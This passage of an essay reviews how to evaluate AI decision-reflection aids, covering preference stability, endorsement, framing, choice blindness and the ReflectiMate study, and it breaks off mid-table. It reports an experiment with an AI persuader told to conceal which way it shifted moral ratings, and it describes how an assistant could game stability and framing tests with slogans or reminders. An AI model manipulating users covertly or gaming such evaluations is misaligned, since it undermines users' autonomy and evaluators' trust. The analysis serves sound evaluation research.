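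The index has a problem because the persuader nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway. A person who felt strongly about nepotism on the first day might give it an 8 and later return to her usual 6. This change would count as +0.25 if she had talked to the persuader, but −0.25 if she had chatted about cats.

The researchers checked for drift by splitting the acts in the neutral condition into those with high and low first ratings. Immediately after the chats, these ratings had not drifted, while ratings in the persuaded condition had moved, which is decent evidence of an immediate effect. But the high ratings in the neutral condition fell over the next two weeks, so drift may explain some of the later result.

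No group had a balanced conversation about the manager's motives. Such a conversation might also have moved extreme ratings toward the middle, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hidden aim from the effect of talking the case through.

| | Thinking partner | Persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 US adults | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 at follow-up |
| Instructions | Support reasoning, recommend nothing | Move the rating, conceal the direction |
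| Conversation | One, up to ten minutes | Four, five minutes each |
| Comparison | Reading AI text about the same dilemma | Chatting about a neutral topic |
| Outcome | General value priorities | Ratings of the acts discussed |
| Later measurement | After a new dilemma, same session | Same acts, two weeks later |
| Result | Difference near zero | Difference still present |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that deliberate persuasion lasts longer than accidental influence. But one persuader with lasting effects is enough to cast doubt on stability as a measure of better preferences. An evaluator who first questioned the persuader's users right after the conversation would find their ratings nearly unchanged two weeks later, so the persuader would pass a stability test. The same evaluator would score the thinking partner lower, although neither experiment shows whose users ended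 up with better values.

### Rival principles that both lasted

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of lasting influence. In this study, 124 people first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and judged them again. One version reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences for overall wellbeing. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas once more without AI. The researchers estimated each person's leaning toward rules and leaning toward consequences separately.

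Each model strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other about the same. After two weeks, the shift toward rules had partly faded, though that leaning was still well above its starting point. The shift toward consequences had not faded significantly. Lyu and colleagues tested the two declines separately, so their results don't establish that one was larger than the other. The gap between the groups shrank on both measures, from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for rules and from 0.98 to 0.73 for consequences.

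No group talked to a neutral assistant, so the study didn't measure how much discussing the dilemmas would by itself have changed people. But random assignment supports the conclusion that the choice of model made a lasting difference. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting difference as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments rather than merely gone along with them. That may be right, but people can sincerely hold a view that somebody else chose for them. It is also hard to treat persistence as a sign of improvement when arguments for two rival moral theories both had lasting effects.

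### Why people give the same answer twice

Researchers call agreement between two answers to the same question test-retest stability. Some disagreement is just noise. Imagine someone with a settled preference who nevertheless gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, because she is tired or has just argued with her partner. The chance that two of her answers agree is

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

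In a group of such people, 18% would seem to have changed their minds although nobody had.

Other influences make answers look more stable than the underlying preferences. The woman may remember what she said last time and repeat it. Participants in the study of rival principles might also have remembered their earlier judgments, since they saw the same 20 dilemmas each time. The woman may also have resigned and told her friends by the time she is asked again, which would make it difficult and embarrassing to admit that she would rather stay. An assistant could exploit these effects by giving her a memorable slogan about who she is or by encouraging her to announce her decision early.

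But if her circumstances change, for example because her partner's father dies or the new employer announces layoffs, she has good reason to give a different answer. A preference that stayed the same after news like that would be more stable but worse.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, took care to limit the effect of memory. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of children, years on the waiting list and years of life expected from a transplant. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time to make repeated pairs hard to recognise. Asking twice within a session also helps to separate noise from slower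 change.

The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were less stable when a participant found the choice harder and when they took more features into account. Longer deliberation was also modestly associated with less stability.

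If an evaluator scored participants on stability, the best strategy in this task would be to pick one feature, such as the number of children, and ignore everything else. The steadiest participants moved toward this strategy, starting with relatively simple patterns of choice and coming to rely even more on their most important feature. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these people had worked out what mattered to them or had become tired.

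The link with deliberation does not show that thinking makes preferences unstable. People take longer over close choices, and a long pause may only mean that someone was interrupted. The least stable group also answered faster than another unstable group. And 1,410 people took part in at least some of the study, so the 404 may be unusually persistent. Still, the woman's decision looks much more like the difficult comparisons than the easy ones. The careful helper makes it harder by bringing up her partner's father, which may well make her answer less stable.

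### Asking whether people still approve

Later endorsement is a different test from stability, because the woman might stop wanting the job but still think she was right to have wanted it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, express a similar idea as a constraint on what an AI system may do. They call everything that happens over a period τ. This includes the system's actions and any changes in the user's circumstances, beliefs and preferences. Her preferences at the end of the period are θ_T. The constraint is

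D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by her final preferences. It is high if she thinks a readily available alternative would have been better. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

The difficulty is that the assistant can influence θ_T. Suppose that at first the woman values staying at 70 and moving at 40. After months of conversations about her ambition, she values staying at 50 and moving at 80, and she moves. She has no reason for dissatisfaction under her final preferences, but she has lost 30 points under her original ones. The assistant could have met the constraint by helping her find a better life or by changing what she counts as better. Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require limits on manipulation, among other things. Their proposal is a theoretical sketch and leaves open how to measure D.

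Researchers can show people an old answer and ask whether they still agree with it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 people from 52 countries who had written a few sentences in late 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. About 22 months later, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. They had gained a lot of experience with language models by then, and the share who used them daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

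The participants could also edit their statements, and 46.8% did. Only 8% had not agreed with their original statement, so at least 39% must have changed one they had agreed with. The average edit was 121 characters. That is enough to add a whole sentence to statements that were originally only two to five sentences long, though Kirk and colleagues call it small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

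The edits suggest that it is easy to say yes to "do you still agree?" People find it hard to reject a reasonable paragraph they wrote themselves. These participants probably did have fairly stable views, but a stronger test would have asked them to write a new statement before seeing the old one.

People were more critical in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small study of everyday AI use. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate an AI conversation when it happened and again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. They rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down.

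The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the differences on the other four measures were not, so the drop could be due to chance. Most of the conversations were about homework. The interviews are more useful than the ratings. One participant read about a workplace policy in ChatGPT, confidently told colleagues about it, and then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Others ran the code an AI had written or compared its travel advice with other websites.

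These people could find out that they had trusted an answer too much, whereas nothing in particular would have shown the participants in *PRISM-X* that their wishes were mistaken. Later approval is better evidence when the person has had some chance to discover a mistake. If the woman says after a year that she was right to value the higher salary, it matters whether she has checked how much of it was left after rent.

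### Approval of choices that people never made

Experiments on choice blindness show how easily people can be led to approve of something they didn't choose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

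Preferring one stranger's face to another is a weak preference, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They secretly switched some of the answers people had just given in a survey to the opposite position. In the first experiment, with 140 people, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for "their" position. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

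An AI assistant could produce this effect without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it notes that the woman puts her career first, when she had only said that she was tired of feeling guilty about her career. A month later it reminds her of this preference and asks why it matters to her. She may well accept the note, as one man accepted an AI's claim that he didn't really think about his country's security, and then give good reasons for it. The monthly check-ins, which were meant to test the preference, would strengthen it.

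Psychologists have tested for decades whether choosing something makes people like it more. They ask people to rate several items, choose between two that they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this can happen even if choosing doesn't change people's preferences.

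For example, the woman rates two flats in the new city 6 out of 10. Her rating of the second is accurate, but her true liking for the first is either 7 or 5. If it is 7, she chooses the first flat and later rates the flats 7 and 6. If it is 5, she chooses the second and later rates them 5 and 6. Either way, the chosen flat ends up a point ahead, although her liking for each flat never changed. She chose according to a preference that her first ratings didn't show. Chen and Risen confirmed the problem with people who ranked the items twice before making any choice. The item that they later chose still appeared to have risen.

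This criticism rules out one kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that choices have no effect. Kanwal and Tran read later research as finding that choices do change preferences, most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. The choice-blindness experiments also avoid much of the problem, because the experimenter decides which answers to reverse. But an evaluator of a reflection aid could easily make the same mistake. If users who moved like the new city more than they predicted, they may have grown to like it because they chose it, or they may always have liked it more than they said. Comparing movers with stayers can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing everyone randomly assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to something else at least shows what the assistant changed on average.

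### Whose verdict should count

The woman may view the move differently before the conversation, that evening and two years later. Before the conversation, the assistant hasn't influenced her, but she knows the least. Two years later, she knows what the city is like, but she has also spent that time with colleagues who admire people for working until nine.

One strict solution is to require every version of her to agree. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a rule from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts an AI system's policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran think it would often be the recommendation. A reflection aid that followed the rule could ask almost no questions.

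Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a change in preference should count depends on why it happened. A change from new values or better reasoning should usually count, while one from fatigue should not. They add that researchers can't tell which kind of change happened from records of people's choices alone, and so also need people's reasons.

That seems right. Her later self knows whether eating dinner alone bothers her, which her first self could only guess. But two years at the firm could also have changed how she ranks career and family without teaching her anything about either. If her selves disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement rather than average their answers.

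### Asking again without showing the old answer

Blind re-elicitation is a partial remedy. The evaluator asks the woman what she prefers without reminding her of her earlier answer or showing her the assistant's notes.

An evaluator could measure how much difference it makes to remind users of their old answers. In an invented trial, 200 users say which option they prefer, and a month later the evaluator randomly divides them into two groups of 100. In the group that sees their old answers, 92 say they still agree with them, while in the group that answers afresh, 75 give the same answer as before. The reminder accounts for the 17-point gap. If noise alone would leave 82 of the 100 answers unchanged, as in the earlier example, then 75 also suggests that some people really changed their minds. The evaluator would have missed both findings if everyone had seen their old answers.

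Blind questions would improve a study like *PRISM-X* by removing the effect of the reminder, but they would not remove the influence of the original conversation. In the political experiments, people's attitudes were still shifted when they rated the issues afresh a week later. The Hong Kong follow-up also asked people to rate the same acts again, and the persuader's effect was still there. Rewording the question would be a further check, since people who had only memorised an answer might respond differently.

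The woman also knows what she chose, and a year after moving, living in the new city may affect all her answers about the job. It is therefore best to ask her again before she signs the contract, perhaps a week after the session, when changing her mind is still easy. If her answer is different, the evaluator can ask what she has learned since. If it is the same, the evaluator should ask for her reasons before showing her the assistant's summary, and check whether she mentions anything that was not in it.

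## Reconsidered gambles: whether a good preference survives rewording

An evaluator can also test whether a preference is settled by rewording the options and seeing whether the person still gives the same answer. This checks for framing invariance and doesn't require a month's wait.

The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 published a problem asking people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600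 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least about half of these people would have answered differently with the other wording. Those who would have can't have had a settled preference between the programs, because their answer depended on the description when the facts were the same. The woman with the job offer could be in the same position. She might accept if the assistant says she will keep half the raise after rent, and decline if it says rent will take half the raise.

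### Showing people their own inconsistencies

People who answer only one version of the disease problem never find out that the wording influenced them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students their own inconsistent choices and asked what they wanted to do about them.

The students imagined investing for retirement and chose between plans that would give them different amounts to spend each year. In one version, the riskier of two plans could pay $225,000, $108,000 or $52,000 a year. One screen showed it as two successive 50-50 steps. Another showed the same plan as a single draw, with the steps multiplied out to chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. In about a quarter of such comparisons, students preferred different plans on the two screens.

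Students then saw both choices on one computer screen and answered whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. They could change either choice, swap both or keep both. If a student's choices ran in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, she was asked to rank the plans but could refuse. As a check, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed.

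Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure. Across both sessions, they revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs to agree and changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. They also revised 73% of their circular choices.

| Kind of inconsistency | Start of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between descriptions | 22.4% | 8.4% |
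| Two steps or a single draw | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Having turned down a safe plan first, or not | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Circular choices | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Revised choices tended to be slightly riskier. But using a statistical model, Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the students' underlying attitude to risk, while the variance of random errors fell by about 70%. They argue that most students were fairly willing to take risks all along, so they chose riskier options more often once they made fewer errors, though this depends on the model being right.

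In 46% of their explanations for revising, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for being consistent, but the second sounds more like constructing a preference during the experiment than correcting a mistake.

Students may also have revised their choices simply because they disliked being shown that they were inconsistent. The pairs that already agreed can't rule this out, because only the screens for inconsistent pairs pointed out the inconsistency. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared the two sessions. If students were only trying to look consistent, their revised choices in one session would have no particular reason to match those in the other. Agreement between the sessions was 68.1% for the initial choices and 72.2% for the final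 ones. This is some evidence that students were moving toward the same preferences each time, but the gain is small compared with the drop in inconsistency.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules were axioms, the basic assumptions of theories of rational choice. According to one, a person who picks the black lottery from black, grey and white should still pick black if white is removed.

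The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, decided whether to have each rule determine their choices or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. On average, about 85% selected the rule, but only 11% selected nonsense rules that prescribed the opposite, so participants weren't just agreeing to whatever they saw. They then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

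Finally, participants saw each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Response to a conflict | Real rules (468 conflicts) | Nonsense rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

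Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding that it breaks the rule. By that standard, nearly half of these choices were mistakes. The share ranged from 78% for the rule about the grey and white lotteries to 29% for a rule against taking a lottery with plainly worse chances. That second rule was the most popular, so participants may have had trouble seeing how it applied to their choices, and some may have been tired.

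A simplified online version with 500 people is less encouraging. It tested one rule, known as independence, and its nonsense opposite. When participants' choices broke a rule, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time, and this rate was the same for the real rule and the nonsense one. Online participants probably paid less attention, but the result shows that people will sometimes change their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense.

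### Arguments that persuade in both directions

Independence is also the rule people have argued about most. The French economist Maurice Allais challenged it with two choices, which *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* sets out with their usual amounts. They are easiest to compare as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Tickets | First choice, safer | First choice, riskier | Second choice, safer | Second choice, riskier |
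|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 11 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so only the first 11 tickets should matter, and those are identical in the two choices. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice included this rule, but he broke it himself when Allais gave him the problem. He later reversed one of his choices and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought there was no error, since being certain of a million is worth something in itself.

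Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 by giving 29 people a version of the problem, showing each person an argument against their choices, and then asking them to choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the rule more compelling, yet most of them followed the rule in Allais's problem.

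Those experiments were small and the money was imaginary. When researchers repeated the first one with 147 people and real payments, 32 of the 60 who had broken the rule switched to obeying it after reading the case for it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it after reading the case against. The share of people who broke the rule was about 41% both before and after the arguments.

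These results conflict less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's than they seem to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which introduces a rule in the abstract and asks whether people endorse it, with experiments that confront people directly. Another difference is that Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument for breaking a rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not. If an assistant explains only why users should be consistent, they will probably become more consistent, but that won't show that they would have rejected the argument against consistency.

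### Whether thinking harder helps

If careful thought removed framing effects, a smaller effect would be a good sign that an aid had made people think. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) found that whether thoughtful people resist framing depends on how researchers run the test. It compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. Both groups were about equally susceptible to framing when each person saw only one wording, but the people who enjoy thinking hard were more consistent when each person saw both.

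This is probably because they noticed that the second question was the first one reworded. That skill is useful, but it may not help the woman, who will probably hear her offer described in only one way. Comparing separate groups who each see one wording is therefore closer to her situation than asking the same person twice.

Asking people to write down their reasons has also had mixed results. In a review of the experiments, Benjamin and colleagues report that Miller and Fagley found it eliminated the effect of describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Sieck and Yates found in three experiments that it reduced the effect without eliminating it. A conversation with an assistant might do about as well, though the experiments used brief tasks about imaginary choices.

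### Orderly answers around a meaningless number

People can also rank products consistently when an irrelevant number has affected how much they would pay for them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, had business students turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products and then named the most they would pay. Those with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

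Later experiments by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects, so the keyboard figures may exaggerate how easily a number can shift people's valuations. Even a weak effect would be a problem for an evaluator. Suppose an assistant opens by asking the woman whether she would move for an extra $40,000. She then says she would need $35,000 to move to this city, $50,000 to move somewhere farther away and $20,000 to move somewhere closer. These answers are consistent with one another, and she might repeat them however the evaluator words the questions. If the assistant had opened with $10,000, she might have given an equally consistent set of much lower figures.

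### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this general approach "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

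They use the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. He wants cake in one situation and fruit in the other without having miscalculated anything, so unlimited powers of reasoning would not settle which he "really" prefers. The woman's wish to move could depend on the description in the same way. Logic might require her to give the same answer to both descriptions, but it can't determine whether that answer should be yes or no.

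This seems right, so an evaluator shouldn't present a consistent answer as the discovery of a hidden true preference. But reconsideration can be worthwhile even if no such preference exists. Benjamin and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who regards a purified preference as an account of what matters most to someone. That person can accept or dispute the account. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants also chose, with money at stake, to let consistency rules decide for them, so people may want consistency for its own sake.

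People differ in how much they want their preferences to be consistent. Benjamin and colleagues asked their returning students about a man who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half could imagine feeling that way about something. An evaluator could ask the woman whether it bothers her that her answer depends on the wording, and count the inconsistency against the aid only if it does.

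### Rewording the question after an AI session

To apply the test to a reflection aid, the evaluator would randomly assign people facing similar decisions to the aid or to no aid, and then randomly assign each person one of two descriptions of the same offer. The gap between the descriptions shows how much the wording matters. In this invented example, the figures are the shares who want to accept:

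| Group | Wording about gains | Wording about losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Careful helper | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| Steerer | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

The careful helper reduced the gap by 10 points. The steerer reduced it by more, because when nearly everyone wants to accept, the wording can change very few choices. The evaluator therefore has to report the acceptance rate as well as the gap. A trial would need about 780 people in each of four groups (aid or no aid, with each of the two wordings) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point reduction in the gap when acceptance is near 50%.

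Comparing separate groups can also hide changes that cancel out. If talk of gains attracts some users and puts off just as many who dislike a sales pitch, the averages will match even though the wording affected many people. Asking each person both ways would reveal this, ideally with a few days and other questions in between. To allow for noise, the evaluator should give some people the same wording twice. If 18% of them change their answers, compared with 27% of those who see new wording, the rewording accounts for nine percentage points.

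The same design can test the effect of option order, with "accept" first for half the users and "decline" first for the rest. It can also test the effect of the assistant's persona. A breezy career coach could ask half the users the final question and a cautious adviser could ask the other half, with both giving the same facts. If more users want the job when the coach asks than when the adviser does, the persona is affecting their preferences.

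### Passing the test with a slogan

A slogan about who she is can keep the woman's answers consistent across wordings as well as over time. If the assistant has taught her the rule that her career comes first, she can apply it to every version of the question without thinking about it. The rule may not need to be a good one, since some of the online participants revised their choices to fit a nonsense rule. A memorised answer such as "I'm taking the job" would keep her answers just as consistent.

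To catch this, the evaluator can sometimes change the facts. Suppose the father recovers, the raise shrinks by half, or the employer agrees to three days a week of remote work. A user who has thought about her situation should often be able to say which of these would change her mind and why, while someone repeating a slogan will tend to give the same answer to all of them.

It isn't always obvious whether the evaluator has changed the facts or only the words. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the program sound better than one under which exactly 400 die. Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks. If a recruiter says that one in ten new employees leaves within a year, rather than that nine in ten stay, the woman may reasonably wonder whether he is warning her. Before the trial, the evaluator could ask people who don't face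 the decision whether the two descriptions give the same information.

The users' own view also matters. When Benjamin and colleagues' students left a pair of choices inconsistent, 57% of their explanations were that the situations differed enough to justify different choices. For example, many continued to choose differently when they had already turned down a safe plan. Similarly, the phrase "giving up your present job" might remind the woman of a security she had forgotten to consider, in which case it would be unfair to call her change of mind a framing error. The evaluator could show her both descriptions side by side, ask which answer she stands by, and find out whether she learned anything from the second description that the assistant should have raised.

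## The ReflectiMate study: scoring the reasoning instead of the choice

Because a process measure scores how the woman deliberated, an evaluator can apply it before anyone knows how the move turned out.

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test an AI agent much like the careful helper. The 128 participants were each facing a big life decision, such as whether to quit a job, have a child or move to another city. They first wrote down their thoughts alone until they had nothing to add, then talked to one of two chatbots for at least ten turns. Both chatbots ran on the same language model, Phi-4, and had instructions to broaden and deepen the person's reflection. Both asked one question at a time and gave no advice. One chatbot, ReflectiMate, kept a structured record of the person's thoughts and used it to choose questions, while the baseline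 relied on the conversation so far.

### Breadth and depth

ReflectiMate sorts thoughts into three main categories. Internal thoughts are about feelings and values, external ones are about facts, circumstances and other people, and experiential ones are about the past. It also records elaborations, which are reasons or details that support a thought without adding a new one. Its scores are:

- breadth of a category = the number of distinct thoughts in it
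- depth of a thought = 1 + the number of its elaborations
- coverage of a category = the sum of the depths of its thoughts
- average depth of a category = coverage / breadth

Suppose the woman writes: "The new job pays more. Rent would take half the raise, but the rest would clear my loan. My partner wants to stay because his father is ill. I'd be managing a team. I'm excited."

| Thought | Category | Elaborations | Depth |
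|---|---|---|---|
| The job pays more | External | 2 (rent, loan) | 3 |
| Her partner wants to stay | External | 1 (his father) | 2 |
| She would manage a team | External | 0 | 1 |
| She is excited | Internal | 0 | 1 |

Her external thoughts have a breadth of 3, a coverage of 6 and an average depth of 2. Her internal thoughts score 1 on all three, and her experiential thoughts score 0. If ReflectiMate broadens the conversation, it will ask about past experience. She might then remember that she once moved for a job and was lonely for a year. At other times it picks a thought she has said little about, such as her excitement, and asks her to say more.

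The formulas count every thought equally, so her partner's father and her loan each add one point. If she also mentioned that the new city has good trains and a nice park, her external coverage would rise from 6 to 8.

### More balanced language, but no decision to judge

The ReflectiMate study scored reasoning with LIWC, a program that counts words associated with different psychological processes. The researchers counted emotional words and cognitive words, such as those about causes, insight and doubt. They treated past-tense verbs and words about seeing, hearing and feeling as signs of intuition.

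ReflectiMate's users scored 0.51 standard deviations lower on cognitive language than users of the baseline agent, 0.35 higher on emotional language and 0.24 higher on intuitive language. In a questionnaire, 72% of ReflectiMate's users agreed that the agent's questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the baseline group. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the questions had helped them elaborate, with 72% of ReflectiMate's users and 79% of the baseline group agreeing.

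The study did not measure decision outcomes. Participants did not have to reach a decision, and the researchers did not follow up to see what they chose or how it went. Many may have been close to deciding already, since before they started, their median rating for how clear they were about the decision was 4 out of 5.

Tarvirdians and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that ReflectiMate preserved people's dominant style of thinking while the baseline agent pushed everyone toward cognitive language. They grouped participants by the language they had used when writing alone. Among the 31 who had used the most emotional language, emotional language fell by 1.14 standard deviations with either agent. Among the 24 who had used the most intuitive language, intuitive language fell by 1.60 with the baseline agent and 1.86 with ReflectiMate. As with the extreme moral ratings in Hong Kong,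 part of these declines was probably regression to the mean rather than an effect of the agents.

### The agent asks for the words that the test counts

One of ReflectiMate's scripted questions is "What emotions come up when you think about making this decision?" Almost anyone who answers it will use emotional words. Another asks about personal experiences, which people usually describe in the past tense, and the study scores past tense as intuition. The agent therefore prompts people to use language that raises their scores. The questionnaire has the same problem, because it asks whether the agent helped with heart and gut after the scripted questions have mentioned both.

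The baseline agent also had instructions to help users integrate head, heart and gut, but its users still used mostly cognitive words. Keeping a record of what people had said seems to have made the questions more varied, though a form with three boxes labelled "facts", "feelings" and "past experience" might have done the same.

Even simpler changes can raise a process score. In *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, Menon, Zhang and Perrault (2020) asked 80 people in Singapore to reply to a post about immigration. Under the text box, some saw a progress bar that had a word count but no information about immigration. They averaged 6.50 arguments, compared with 5.05 for those who didn't see the bar.

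### Why people leave things out

People seem to overestimate how widely they have thought. In an earlier study, *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), human coders scored 40 people's written reflections on decisions such as moving city or having children. The coders looked for seven kinds of thought, including feelings, difficulties and other people's perspectives. On average, participants rated their reflections 3.9 out of 5 for breadth and 4.0 for depth. But they covered an average of only 3.2 of the seven kinds, and about 80% elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts.

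A narrow reflection can still be a good one. One participant, deciding whether to have children, wrote that their husband had a terminal illness and that they would not have time for a child. That reason might settle the question, and prompting the participant to consider three more kinds of thought could be useless or even cruel.

*Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, August 2026), a follow-up study, examined how people explain such gaps. The researchers modified ReflectiMate to pause whenever it was about to change the direction of the conversation. It told the user what pattern it had detected, such as a focus on feelings, and asked whether they recognised it, why it might be there and what they wanted to explore next. The study covered 232 of these pauses with 62 people facing real decisions.

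Users most often explained that they had deliberately prioritised one aspect (27.6% of cases). In 19.8% they described a personal tendency, such as rationalising negative emotions to avoid confronting them, and in 13.8% they named an emotion or need, such as guilt. Others cited the circumstances of the decision or their usual way of thinking, and in 6.9% of cases users could not give an explanation. Across one set of 19 pauses with similar coverage scores, users gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation the researchers identified. The original ReflectiMate would have treated all 19 the same way.

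Users chose the direction the agent would have taken in only 45.3% of the pauses. In 74.4% of the cases where they continued the conversation, they moved away from the category they had discussed most. This is weak evidence that they wanted to reflect more broadly, because if all three categories were on offer, someone choosing at random would move away 67% of the time. The researchers had also just told users that their thinking was lopsided, and the study had no comparison group.

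The explanations may also be rationalisations, as Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge, but they are still a good reason not to treat every gap in a transcript as a fault. If the woman has not mentioned her partner's father, she may have discussed him with her partner for weeks, so the assistant might ask whether she left him out on purpose.

### Counting reasons on both sides

Argument repertoire is an older process measure from research on political opinion. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, define it as the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion and for the opposite one. They asked Americans why they liked or disliked each political party, then why other people might feel the opposite way. They gave one point for each relevant reason.

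The woman might say that she wants the job because it pays more and she would manage a team. When asked why somebody else might stay, she mentions the ill father, the high rent and having no friends in the new city. She scores 2 + 3 = 5. A user of the flattering assistant might give five reasons to go and none to stay, which also scores 5. An evaluator therefore needs to report the two counts separately.

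Cappella and colleagues found the measure reliable and report evidence that it is valid. People with higher scores were more likely to attend online political discussions and contribute to them, and people who took part tended to score higher on the issues discussed. But well-informed people may be more willing to join discussions in the first place. *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, by Price, Cappella and Nir, used a survey of 1,684 Americans to examine whether disagreement in political conversations helps people understand other views. *Citizens Deliberating Online* (Price, 2009) reports that people who perceived more disagreement were more aware of the reasons for opposing opinions. They may also have been less likely to participate in politics, so knowing the other side's reasons might make it harder to act.

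The score doesn't depend on whether a reason is true. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, researchers measured accuracy with separate knowledge questions and counted a reason as relevant if it was considered plausible in public debate. That rule works for political parties, but there is no public debate about whether this woman should move, so the scorer would have to decide whether "I've always wanted to live by the sea" counts.

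### Scoring how the reasons fit together

Argument repertoire also ignores how reasons relate to each other. Integrative complexity, which the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock developed for studying political texts, measures this on a scale from 1 to 7. It combines differentiation, which is recognising more than one legitimate view or aspect, with integration, which is connecting them. Invented passages by the woman might score as follows:

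| Score | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
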